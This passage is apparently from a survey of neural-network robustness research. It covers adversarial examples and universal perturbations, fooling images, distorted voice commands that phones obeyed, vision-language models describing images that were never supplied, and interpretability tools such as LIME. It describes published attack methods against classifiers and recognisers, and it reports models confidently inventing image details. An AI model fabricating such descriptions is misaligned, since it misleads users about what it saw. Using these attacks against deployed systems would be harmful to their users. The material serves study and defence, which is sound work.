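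On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A classifier with no middle layers misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The changes were visible, since each pixel shifted by a quarter of the range from black to white, about four times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues had needed. People can still read the digits easily because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white.

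The linear account also predicts that a model built from strongly non-linear units should behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one whose units respond only to images close to a stored pattern. It still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Such units do not generalise well, however, and when the group tried to build deeper networks from similar units, the networks had high error rates even on the training images.

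### Training on adversarial examples

Because the new method was so cheap, they could generate fresh adversarial examples at every step of training. In what they called adversarial training, the cost is an average of the ordinary cost and the cost on the altered image:

$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J\bigl(\theta,\, x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\, y\bigr)$$

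Training the network on altered digits cut its error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate on altered digits at 86.2%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out. The network trained on altered digits still had an average confidence of 81.4% when it misread one, so its confidence scores were little help in spotting errors.

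The 17.9% also measures resistance to only one attack, the single-step method the network was trained against. A longer search may find harmful changes that a single step misses, and this became a persistent problem for research on defences. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that other researchers had already shown to be weaker than first reported, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*.

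### Printed photographs and universal patterns

Until mid-2016, the experimenters fed altered pixels straight into the network. A robot or a car receives images through a camera, and a change of two brightness levels might well be lost in printing, lighting and the lens. In July 2016, a month after the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, Kurakin and colleagues reported that Google's Inception network still misclassified a large fraction of the adversarial images they had printed and photographed with a phone.

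*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the prints also misled a phone app running a different model from the one used to make them. However, they seemed to work only when they were right in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) surveys the argument that followed. Some researchers claimed that a moving car would be safe because its view of a sign keeps changing. Others then designed markings for road signs that misled a sign classifier at high rates in drive-by tests, and others made 3D-printed objects that had the same effect.

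In October 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a separate calculation for each image was unnecessary. They looked for one pattern $v$ that changes the network's answer on most images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_x\bigl(f(x+v) \ne f(x)\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The first condition limits the size of the pattern, and the second sets the share of images for which it must change the answer. The algorithm goes through each image in a training set. When the current pattern fails to change the answer, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total back within the limit.

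"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" tested whether adding the same small pattern to every image could change a network's answers. It used 10,000 training images to compute a pattern for each of six networks, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the answers, depending on the network. In a comparison on one of the networks, a universal pattern changed 85% of the answers, while random patterns of equal magnitude changed only 10%. The patterns also worked on networks they were not computed for, an effect that Szegedy and colleagues had seen on digits but that was much stronger here. A pattern computed for one network changed at least 39% of the answers of any other, and the pattern for the VGG-19 network changed at least 53%.

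Further training on images with such patterns helped only a little. After one round, new patterns changed 76.2% of the most vulnerable network's answers, down from 93.7% before the training. After a second round, the figure was 80.0%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced the effect to similarities in the networks' weaknesses around different photographs. For each of many photographs, they computed the direction of the smallest change that altered the network's answer, and found that most of these directions lay close to a small common subspace. A random pattern drawn from 100 dimensions of that subspace changed about 38% of answers, nearly four times as many as an unrestricted random pattern.

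### The dispute over causes

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of extremely low probability. A test set would almost never include an image from one of these pockets, yet there would be a pocket close to nearly every image, much as there is a fraction close to every number. This would explain how networks could score well on tests and still fail on slightly altered images, but they offered it only as a possibility.

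Goodfellow and colleagues argued against the idea that these errors lie in isolated pockets. When they moved a digit steadily further in the harmful direction, the sums for the ten classes changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which isolated pockets would not produce. Pockets also fail to explain why an image altered to fool one network can fool others, or why different networks often make the same mistake. When a maxout network and a simple classifier were both wrong about an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The group did not claim that linearity explained every case. Universal patterns later made isolated pockets even less plausible, because a single pattern changes the answer for most images.

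Linearity explains how small changes add up but not why the network has weights in those places to begin with. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the weights respond to real patterns in the data that people don't notice. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they call a numerical feature $f$ of an image useful if it tends to agree with the label,

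$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[y\, f(x)\bigr] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A feature is useful and non-robust if it helps a network predict the right label, yet small changes to the image can make it point to a wrong one. Ordinary training encourages networks to use such features because the training loss doesn't measure how they behave under attack.

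"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a main experiment using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", though any person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

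The network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly when the new labels had been chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class had a fixed replacement, such as cat for every dog. Guessing gives 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. The second result is stronger evidence despite the lower score. With random labels, a little useful information about the visible objects might leak into the new labels, and Gabriel Goh found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy. With fixed replacements, a network that relied on visible features such as ears and tails would learn to give the wrong answer every time. The invisible changes must therefore have contained information that holds for real cats.

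The group also rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was fairly resistant to attack, which suggests that the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

This account explains transfer well, because two networks trained on similar photographs will find similar patterns in them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

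Non-robust features are only part of the explanation for adversarial examples, and the researchers who proposed this explanation did not claim otherwise. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) offers a test for separating examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs" that do not.

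Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that untrained convolutional networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, so training data cannot be the only cause. For a typical image $x$ with $d$ pixel values, a change of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to reverse a two-way answer. This is essentially the smallest change that can do this, and a single gradient step finds it with a probability of at least 95%.

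The idea of the proof is close to the linear account. With random weights, the network's output is very likely to be no larger than some constant $a$ in either direction. Its slope at the image is very likely to be at least another constant, $C$, and to change by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. So the slope stays above $2C/3$ along the way, and moving that distance downhill lowers the output by at least

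$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than $a$, so a positive output becomes negative. By the same argument, a step that increases the output makes a negative one positive. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers that do not widen much, and with smooth activation functions in place of $\max(0,x)$, but it does not cover trained networks. Training could in principle remove the weakness, but experiments since 2013 show that ordinary training doesn't.

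Two recent groups look for the cause inside the network. A layer with 500 units may need to keep track of thousands of features, and it can do so by giving each feature a direction in the space of unit outputs and letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), the reading for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

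The second term is interference, which stays small on ordinary images because most features are absent. Someone who can adjust the whole image can switch on many weak features at once, all interfering in the same direction.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether adversarial examples result from superposition, the overlap between features when a network represents more of them than it has units. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 units, more overlap made attacks easier, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. Nobody knows how to control superposition in a real image network, so there they could show only the second effect, using an indirect measure.

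In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the best attack on a small artificial network from how its features overlapped. The attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. Attacks made for one network also worked on another 5% of the time when the two had different patterns of overlap, and 98% of the time when the patterns were nearly the same.

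Gorton and Lewis consider it possible that superposition, in which a network packs many features into few units, is the main cause of adversarial examples. This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 classifiers that had no middle layers. They did not have to pack features this way, yet small changes to an image still made them misclassify it. Stevinson and colleagues more cautiously claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

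In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli estimated the dimension of the region of images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and an ordinary network's region for a class such as "cat" extended in about 3,060 dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10 dimensions. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every dimension, then every picture of a dog or an aeroplane must be close to it, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets.

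Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to attack. This is a correlation, and adversarial training may well produce both effects without one causing the other. Still, Goodfellow and colleagues had reached a similar view in 2014, concluding that networks are right only in a thin band around the data and wrong in most of the space beyond it.

Several of these accounts are compatible. Near-linear behaviour could explain how small changes add up, while patterns in the data and overlap inside the network could explain which changes work and why they transfer. But researchers have not settled how much each contributes. Gorton and Lewis found no consensus in 2025, and in July 2026 *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* still listed geometry, non-robust features, linearity and large weights as rival explanations and added another. The dispute is a good example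 of intrinsic opacity because these researchers could read every weight.

### Whether inputs that hardly ever occur matter

Researchers computed all of these images. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how often these inputs occur naturally, but their noise tests suggest that such inputs are very rare. A speech recogniser in a café encounters loud background noise every day, but a camera is unlikely to add the one pattern in a vast number that makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

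In 2018, Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a related objection to the dozens of papers that had justified work on invisible changes as a matter of security. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need the change to be invisible, and did not find a convincing one. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every network. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. Pirates who stream boxing matches crop the picture, because their viewers don't mind.

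They also pointed out that stop signs blow over in the wind, and that some people wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to cope with these whether or not its sign classifier resists tiny changes to an image. A classifier that resisted such changes but did worse on ordinary signs would not obviously be an improvement.

The road-sign experiments are only a partial answer. They show that physical attacks can work when the sign is viewed from a moving car, but the markings were conspicuous, much as Gilmer and colleagues would have expected.

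Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment is a better reply, though they did not design it as one. If their interpretation is right, an adversarial example works by changing the same features that the network relies on for ordinary photographs. Altered images may be rare, but every answer the network gives would depend on patterns that people cannot see. A new camera or a different file format might accidentally disturb those patterns, though the experiment did not test that.

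A search can also cause harm when nobody intends it to. Gilmer and colleagues describe adversarial examples as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Suppose a program generates thousands of designs and keeps the ones that a network scores highest. It is then searching for inputs with high scores, much as Szegedy's group did, and may end up with designs that exploit the network's errors, even if such designs are rare among random ones.

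Adversarial examples are therefore weaker evidence about accidents in ordinary use than the tests on noise and accents, which measured conditions that users meet, but they better show how much a test score leaves out. A tiny change to any of the tested images could make networks with error rates under 2% answer wrongly, and nobody had known this from the scores or the weights.

### How robust image models are in 2025 and 2026

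Researchers now usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change. They cannot try every change, so they run a standard set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these failed.

In tests on CIFAR-10, attackers may usually change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Salvatore and colleagues describe an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but none under attack. Ordinary training in 2026 thus leaves a network as vulnerable as AlexNet was in 2013. One of the more robust networks in their study, from 2023, classifies 71.07% correctly under attack. It still gets nearly three images in ten wrong, in a task with only ten classes and very small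 images.

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation and, as Gorton and Lewis note, tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, though it did not in the early MNIST experiments. Training on far more data has not by itself removed the vulnerability to tiny changes. CLIP, a widely used OpenAI model trained on images paired with text, is also vulnerable.

Progress against deliberate changes has therefore been much slower than progress against accidental damage to images, where the best models now outdo people on some benchmarks. Changes of the size allowed on CIFAR-10 do not mislead people who have time to look, but Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that small deliberate changes can fool people who see an image only briefly.

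## Experiments in which meaningless images and sounds were accepted

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) reported that a network assigned pictures resembling static or abstract patterns to familiar classes with near-total confidence. They called these pictures fooling images. Adversarial examples, by contrast, look ordinary to people but mislead a network. The researchers found the fooling images while searching for high-scoring images, which they had hoped would be recognisable.

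### Breeding images by the network's own score

The search used an evolutionary algorithm that kept, for each class, the image with the highest confidence score from the network so far. At every step it picked one of these images, changed it at random and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher for any class than the image kept for that class, it replaced that image. The search needed only the network's scores, not its weights.

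The researchers tried two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stored a number for every pixel (three for a colour pixel). These numbers started as random noise and changed independently of one another. The other encoding was a small formula that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. If the formula passes the horizontal position through a bell curve, the left and right halves match. If it passes the vertical position through a sine wave, the pattern repeats from top to bottom. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already shown that this encoding could produce recognisable pictures, which they bred by choosing the ones they liked.

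On a digit network with an error rate of 0.94%, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. The images looked nothing like handwritten digits, though patterned images for "1" tended to contain vertical bars.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that MNIST was too small, so they repeated the experiment on a copy of AlexNet trained on 1.3 million photographs. Pixel-encoded images did much worse, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. On real photographs, the network's median confidence was 86.7% when it was right and 33.7% when it was wrong. A cut-off high enough to reject half of the patterned images would therefore also have rejected about half of the correctly classified photographs.

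The low figure for pixel-encoded images depended on how long the search ran. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiment and got 25.89% with the 2014 settings, but 99.91% with about six times as many queries per class. They also tested two later designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and added a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the target class's score. The median confidence scores, in per cent, were as follows.

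| Network | Patterned images, 2014 settings | Pixel-encoded, 2014 settings | Pixel-encoded, longer search | Changes to a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8 | 25.9 | 99.9 | 96.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6 | 28.7 | 79.5 | 98.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5 | 95.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 |

ViT-B/16, the newest of the three, was the easiest to fool with pixel noise. The images in the last column were still almost entirely black because the search had changed less than 4% of each one.

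Fooling images also transfer to other networks, though less reliably than their scores might suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the networks agreed on the label of 64.4% of the images bred for one of them, but both gave that label a confidence of at least 99% for only 6.1%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, agreed on about 20%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Images bred against the average scores of three networks still reached a median confidence of 65.2% after 4,000 generations.

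### Retraining on fooling images

Training MNIST networks to recognise fooling images as a separate class did not stop new images from fooling them. Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 patterned fooling images into an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then bred new images to fool it, added 1,000 of those to the class and trained another network, repeating the process until they had fifteen networks, counting the original. The median confidence for newly bred images dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though about a quarter of that network's training images were fooling images.

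On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7% without making the network less accurate on photographs. The researchers suspected that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The new class needed 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, because retraining with fewer did not help. When the researchers gave the network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had apparently learned the style of the image generator rather than the absence of a familiar object. That makes the drop to 11.7% less encouraging, since another kind of search would produce images in a different style.

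Gupta and colleagues tried the same remedy on their three networks but retrained only the last layer. It worked in one case, lowering the median confidence for pixel-encoded images on ResNet-50 from 79.5% to 2.6%. Nearly black images still reached 97% or more on every network, though the search was allowed three times as many queries. The 2014 experiment had retrained all the layers, so these results do not contradict its success on ImageNet.

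### Why confidence can be high far from any example

Nguyen and colleagues attributed their results to how a classifier divides up its input space. A classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given an image, and so assigns every possible image to some class. The photographs of a class may fill only a tiny part of the region the network assigns to that class. An image deep inside that region can get a high score even if it is far from every photograph.

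A model of the joint probability could in principle do better, because

$$p(y, x) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

and a low $p(x)$ would mark the image itself as improbable. Such models could not yet handle images as large as ImageNet's, so the researchers could not test the idea. It was not a sure remedy. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a generative model of digits, one that learns what the inputs look like as well as their labels, still misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples.

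Random noise can fool small networks without an elaborate search for images that do so. In one test, a maxout network trained on MNIST classified 10,000 samples of random noise, and any confidence above 50% counted as an error. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% in the errors. A classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 59.8%, so the problem is not confined to deep networks. A model whose units respond only near stored patterns made no errors.

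Pure noise does not produce every class. Nearly half of the maxout network's errors were "5" and none were "8". To get a chosen class on CIFAR-10, Goodfellow and colleagues moved each noise sample one step in the direction that raised that class's score, which worked 75.3% of the time on average. They could train a network to make no errors on plain noise, but, as with the MNIST retraining, a new search still found inputs that fooled it, in this case noise moved by one such step.

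Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned part of this account into a theorem. Networks built from units with the curve $\max(0,x)$ divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the sum for class $k$ is linear:

$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some point, the input stays in one region for good, and the gap between the sums for classes $k$ and $j$ is

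$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

For almost any $x$, the size of this gap grows without limit, so the confidence score of one class approaches 1. Suppose the leopard picture's sums of 4, 2 and 1 come from such a region and the constants $a_k$ are zero. Tripling every input value gives 12, 6 and 3, and the confidence rises from 0.844 to 0.997. Dividing the sums by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent this, because a larger $\alpha$ offsets the division.

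Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. The random noise in the 2014 digit test also included invalid pixel values, since about half of its values were negative. But the bred images were valid pictures, so networks can be highly confident about meaningless inputs even within the permitted range.

Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to have low confidence on noise images. Training on ordinary noise was not enough, because confidence stayed high on nearby images. At each training step, they therefore searched around each noise image for the image the network classified most confidently, and trained on that. They report that this greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, with little effect on accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative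 Neural Networks* (2023) proves that an extra class can also keep confidence in the real classes from becoming arbitrarily high, if its score is designed to dominate far from the data. An ordinary extra class, like the one in the 2014 experiments, does not guarantee this.

High confidence therefore doesn't prove that an input is familiar. None of these experiments measured how often meaningless inputs get high scores by chance in actual use. Breeding an image takes thousands of queries, and a working camera doesn't output static in which every pixel is independent of its neighbours.

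### Parts, textures and overall shape

Many patterned images contained features of the class the network assigned to them. One classified as "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and one classified as "remote control" had a grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element, the confidence score often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that had learned the overall structure of a remote control should have given a lower score to an image with far too many buttons. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the shape of the whole object.

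In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues proposed a more direct test, called cue conflict. It uses pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and records which class the network chooses. Convolutional networks mostly chose the texture, while people mostly chose the shape. This seemed to confirm the 2014 suspicion, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports a texture preference of 0.77 for a standard ResNet-50 on the original test and 0.49 on a revised one. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised the shape scores of 86 networks, though the objects' shapes had not changed. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards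 texture* (2025) rejects the claim of a texture bias.

Newer kinds of model tend to rely more on shape. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) finds that convolutional networks still lean towards texture, but cites a high shape bias for CLIP with a transformer image encoder. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image encoders mostly relied on texture, but language guidance during training shifted them markedly towards shape.

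Fooling images are only indirect evidence in this dispute. They show that parts and textures can be enough for a high score, but not that a network prefers them when a photograph also contains a clear shape. High scores do not require parts and textures, either. Gupta and colleagues bred nearly black images that contain only scattered dots, with no stitching or buttons, and these score just as high. The account based on regions covers both kinds of image, so it is the better general explanation.

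### Sounds that voice assistants obeyed

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) takes its title from a phrase that Google's voice assistant often mistook for its wake-up call, "OK Google". The researchers distorted recordings of spoken commands and played them to a phone. The assistant obeyed every distorted command selected for the test. More than 95% of listeners transcribed the clear "OK Google" perfectly, while the typical transcription of the distorted version was completely wrong. The gap was smaller for longer commands, whose context gave listeners clues. The researchers had picked the distorted commands from about a thousand candidates, favouring those that listeners found hard to understand, so the results don't show how common such sounds are.

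*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, August 2016) appeared two months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It tested the same approach with background noise and Google's updated recogniser. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the phones or the listeners understood each command.

| Command | Phones, clear | Phones, distorted | Listeners, clear | Listeners, distorted |
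|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90 | 95 | 89 | 22 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75 | 45 | 69 | 24 |
| "Call 911" | 90 | 40 | 87 | 94 |

Only "OK Google" fully fits the description of a sound that machines recognise but people do not understand. The researchers had believed that their distorted "Call 911" was unintelligible, but listeners could understand it. This mistake is a reason to test such claims on people who did not help make the sounds.

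Their most striking result came from an attack that used full knowledge of the recogniser. The recogniser identified the sound in 82 of 100 attempts, while listeners understood such commands in 1 of 377. When the researchers placed one of these sounds between two ordinary spoken phrases, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. But the target was CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser built from Gaussian mixture models and a hidden Markov model. Deep networks were replacing this older method, so the result is not evidence about them.

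Google's recogniser probably contained a deep network, since Google was among the companies that had reported good results with them in 2012. Both groups treated the recogniser as a black box, so they could not say which part of it accepted the sounds. Unlike fooling images, the distorted commands still carried much of the acoustic information in the originals, so the phone arguably recognised them correctly.

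People may also understand more of these sounds than their transcriptions show. Lepori and Firestone (2020) argue that such comparisons can misjudge the overlap between human and machine perception, because people cannot report much of what they perceive. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018) is closer to the work on fooling images, because it used nonsense words. A few of these words triggered commands that no listener heard in them, but the assistant usually either failed to understand or matched the sounds to real words, much as people did.

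Later speech recognisers accepted fewer of the distorted commands. When *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) repeated the experiments, Google Home, Amazon Echo and Microsoft's Cortana recognised only a few of the commands played through the air. The survey also found that the commands remained partly intelligible by a standard acoustic measure.

### Blank, noisy and missing images in 2025 and 2026

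Vision-language models can say that a picture shows nothing, but they often fail to. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images that they had not supplied. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. This differs from accepting a meaningless image, because there was no image and the wording of the question implied that there was one. But unlike a bred image, a missing image can easily occur by accident, for instance when an upload fails.

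Results for blank images vary widely between models. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tested nine open models and found that the Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B committed to an answer in 72%. Larger models of the same generation did no better. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the share of cases in which the blank image affected the model but it still made up an answer rose from 25.5% in the small model to 40.1% in the large one.

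A model that often declines to answer when an image is noisy may still answer when there is no image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) added "unknown" to the possible answers. With strong noise in the image, Gemma-12B and the largest Qwen3 model chose it about 80% of the time, but the other five models chose it at most 16% of the time. With no image, no model chose it more than 11% of the time, and the Qwen3 models never did.

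Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training loss. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall by exactly

$$I(A; V \mid Q)$$

If most answers are easy to guess from the question, the image adds little information about the answer, and training does little to make the model use it. The training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't directly constrain how the model responds to them. This is similar to the 2014 argument about regions without examples.

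Their remedy also resembles the 2014 one. They trained models on questions paired with blank or wrong images, with a refusal as the correct answer. Across ten models, some trained more than once, the rate of unsupported answers to such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped answering questions about blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the right general kind, such as another patient's scan. In four training runs, one model also refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions about valid images. The test used the same kinds of blank and mismatched images as the training, and didn't include images evolved to fool the retrained model, the kind on which the MNIST networks had failed.

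## Inspections that found wrong reasons behind right answers

A model can give the right answer for a reason that will not hold elsewhere, as in the earlier example of the camera tint, and its test score will not reveal this. Studying its mistakes may not help either, because it may make very few, so researchers have to find out what the model relies on when it is right. By 2016 they had several ways to investigate this. People still retell three cases from that period as warnings about neural networks, although no one showed in any of these cases that a deep network had the fault.

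### Naming what a unit responds to

The usual way to interpret a unit was to collect the images that raise its output most and name what they have in common. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's outputs for image $x$, and $e_i$ is a list with 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else, the search is for

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \; \phi(x) \cdot e_i$$

where $I$ is a set of images that the network did not train on.

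When Szegedy and colleagues replaced $e_i$, the vector that selects a single unit, with a random vector, they found traits that were just as easy to name, so a nameable trait is poor evidence that a unit has a particular function. They concluded that the information lies in the layer's outputs as a whole rather than in individual units.

Part of the effect may come from the observers. Images that produce similar activations in a layer often look alike, and people readily find something in common among a dozen similar pictures. But careful measurement, instead of judgement by eye, might still have found single units somewhat cleaner than mixtures of units.

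The method also ignores most of what a unit does. For AlexNet, the group searched the ImageNet validation set for the few photographs that a unit responded to most strongly. Those photographs don't show the unit's weaker responses to the thousands ranked below them, which also feed into the next layer.

### Saliency maps and synthesised images

A saliency map concerns one answer to one image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described the basic version in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, a workshop paper of 2014. Backpropagation gives the slope of the score $S_c$ for class $c$ with respect to every pixel $x_i$, and the program displays the size of each slope as brightness:

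$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Bright areas are where a small change would affect the score most, which are not quite the same as the areas that produced the score. If $S_c$ is the confidence $p$ after the softmax, its slope with respect to the class's own sum before the softmax is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999. The map is therefore faintest for the most confident answers, unless the program uses the sum instead of the confidence.

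In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 blog post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka of Google generated pictures by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a network's score for a chosen class. On its own, this method produces images that mean little to people, much like the fooling images of the year before. They therefore also required the pictures to resemble natural images in simple ways, for instance by having neighbouring pixels vary together.

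When researchers used an image-recognition network to generate pictures of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. Its training images perhaps never showed a dumbbell without somebody lifting it. The pictures revealed that the network had learned something its builders did not intend. They suggest that an arm raises the network's dumbbell score, but they don't show by how much, or whether the network would miss a dumbbell lying on a rack. Testing it on photographs of dumbbells without arms, and of arms without dumbbells, would have been more direct.

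### How LIME explains a single answer

The method that became best known needs no access to the model's weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, called it LIME, for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". To explain an answer about a photograph, the program divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches, and records the model's score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum $g$ to those scores by minimising

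$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's score for the altered copy $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are still visible. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes copies closer to the original count more. Only a few patches may have a nonzero weight, so that a person can understand the result.

Suppose a model gives a photograph a wolf score of 0.90. With the animal's ears greyed out the score is 0.85, with the snow greyed out it is 0.20, and with both gone it is 0.15. The sum that fits these four scores is

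$$g = 0.15 + 0.70 \times \text{snow} + 0.05 \times \text{ears}$$

and anyone can see that the model is mostly responding to snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple product-review classifiers that they had trained to use at most ten words per review, so they already knew which words each prediction depended on. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also tried it on Inception, Google's deep image network, which had labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one. LIME's explanation picked out the fretboard, which made the error understandable.

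A collection of old newsgroup messages was a standard test for telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. A classifier based on word counts got 94.0% of the test messages right, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which belonged to the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages for each of the two classes. The classifier was right on 57.3% of them, against 50% for guessing. A version trained after people had removed many of the misleading words scored lower on the newsgroup test, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues remark that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with this fault. Nobody had planted the fault, which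 makes it better evidence than the paper's more famous example.

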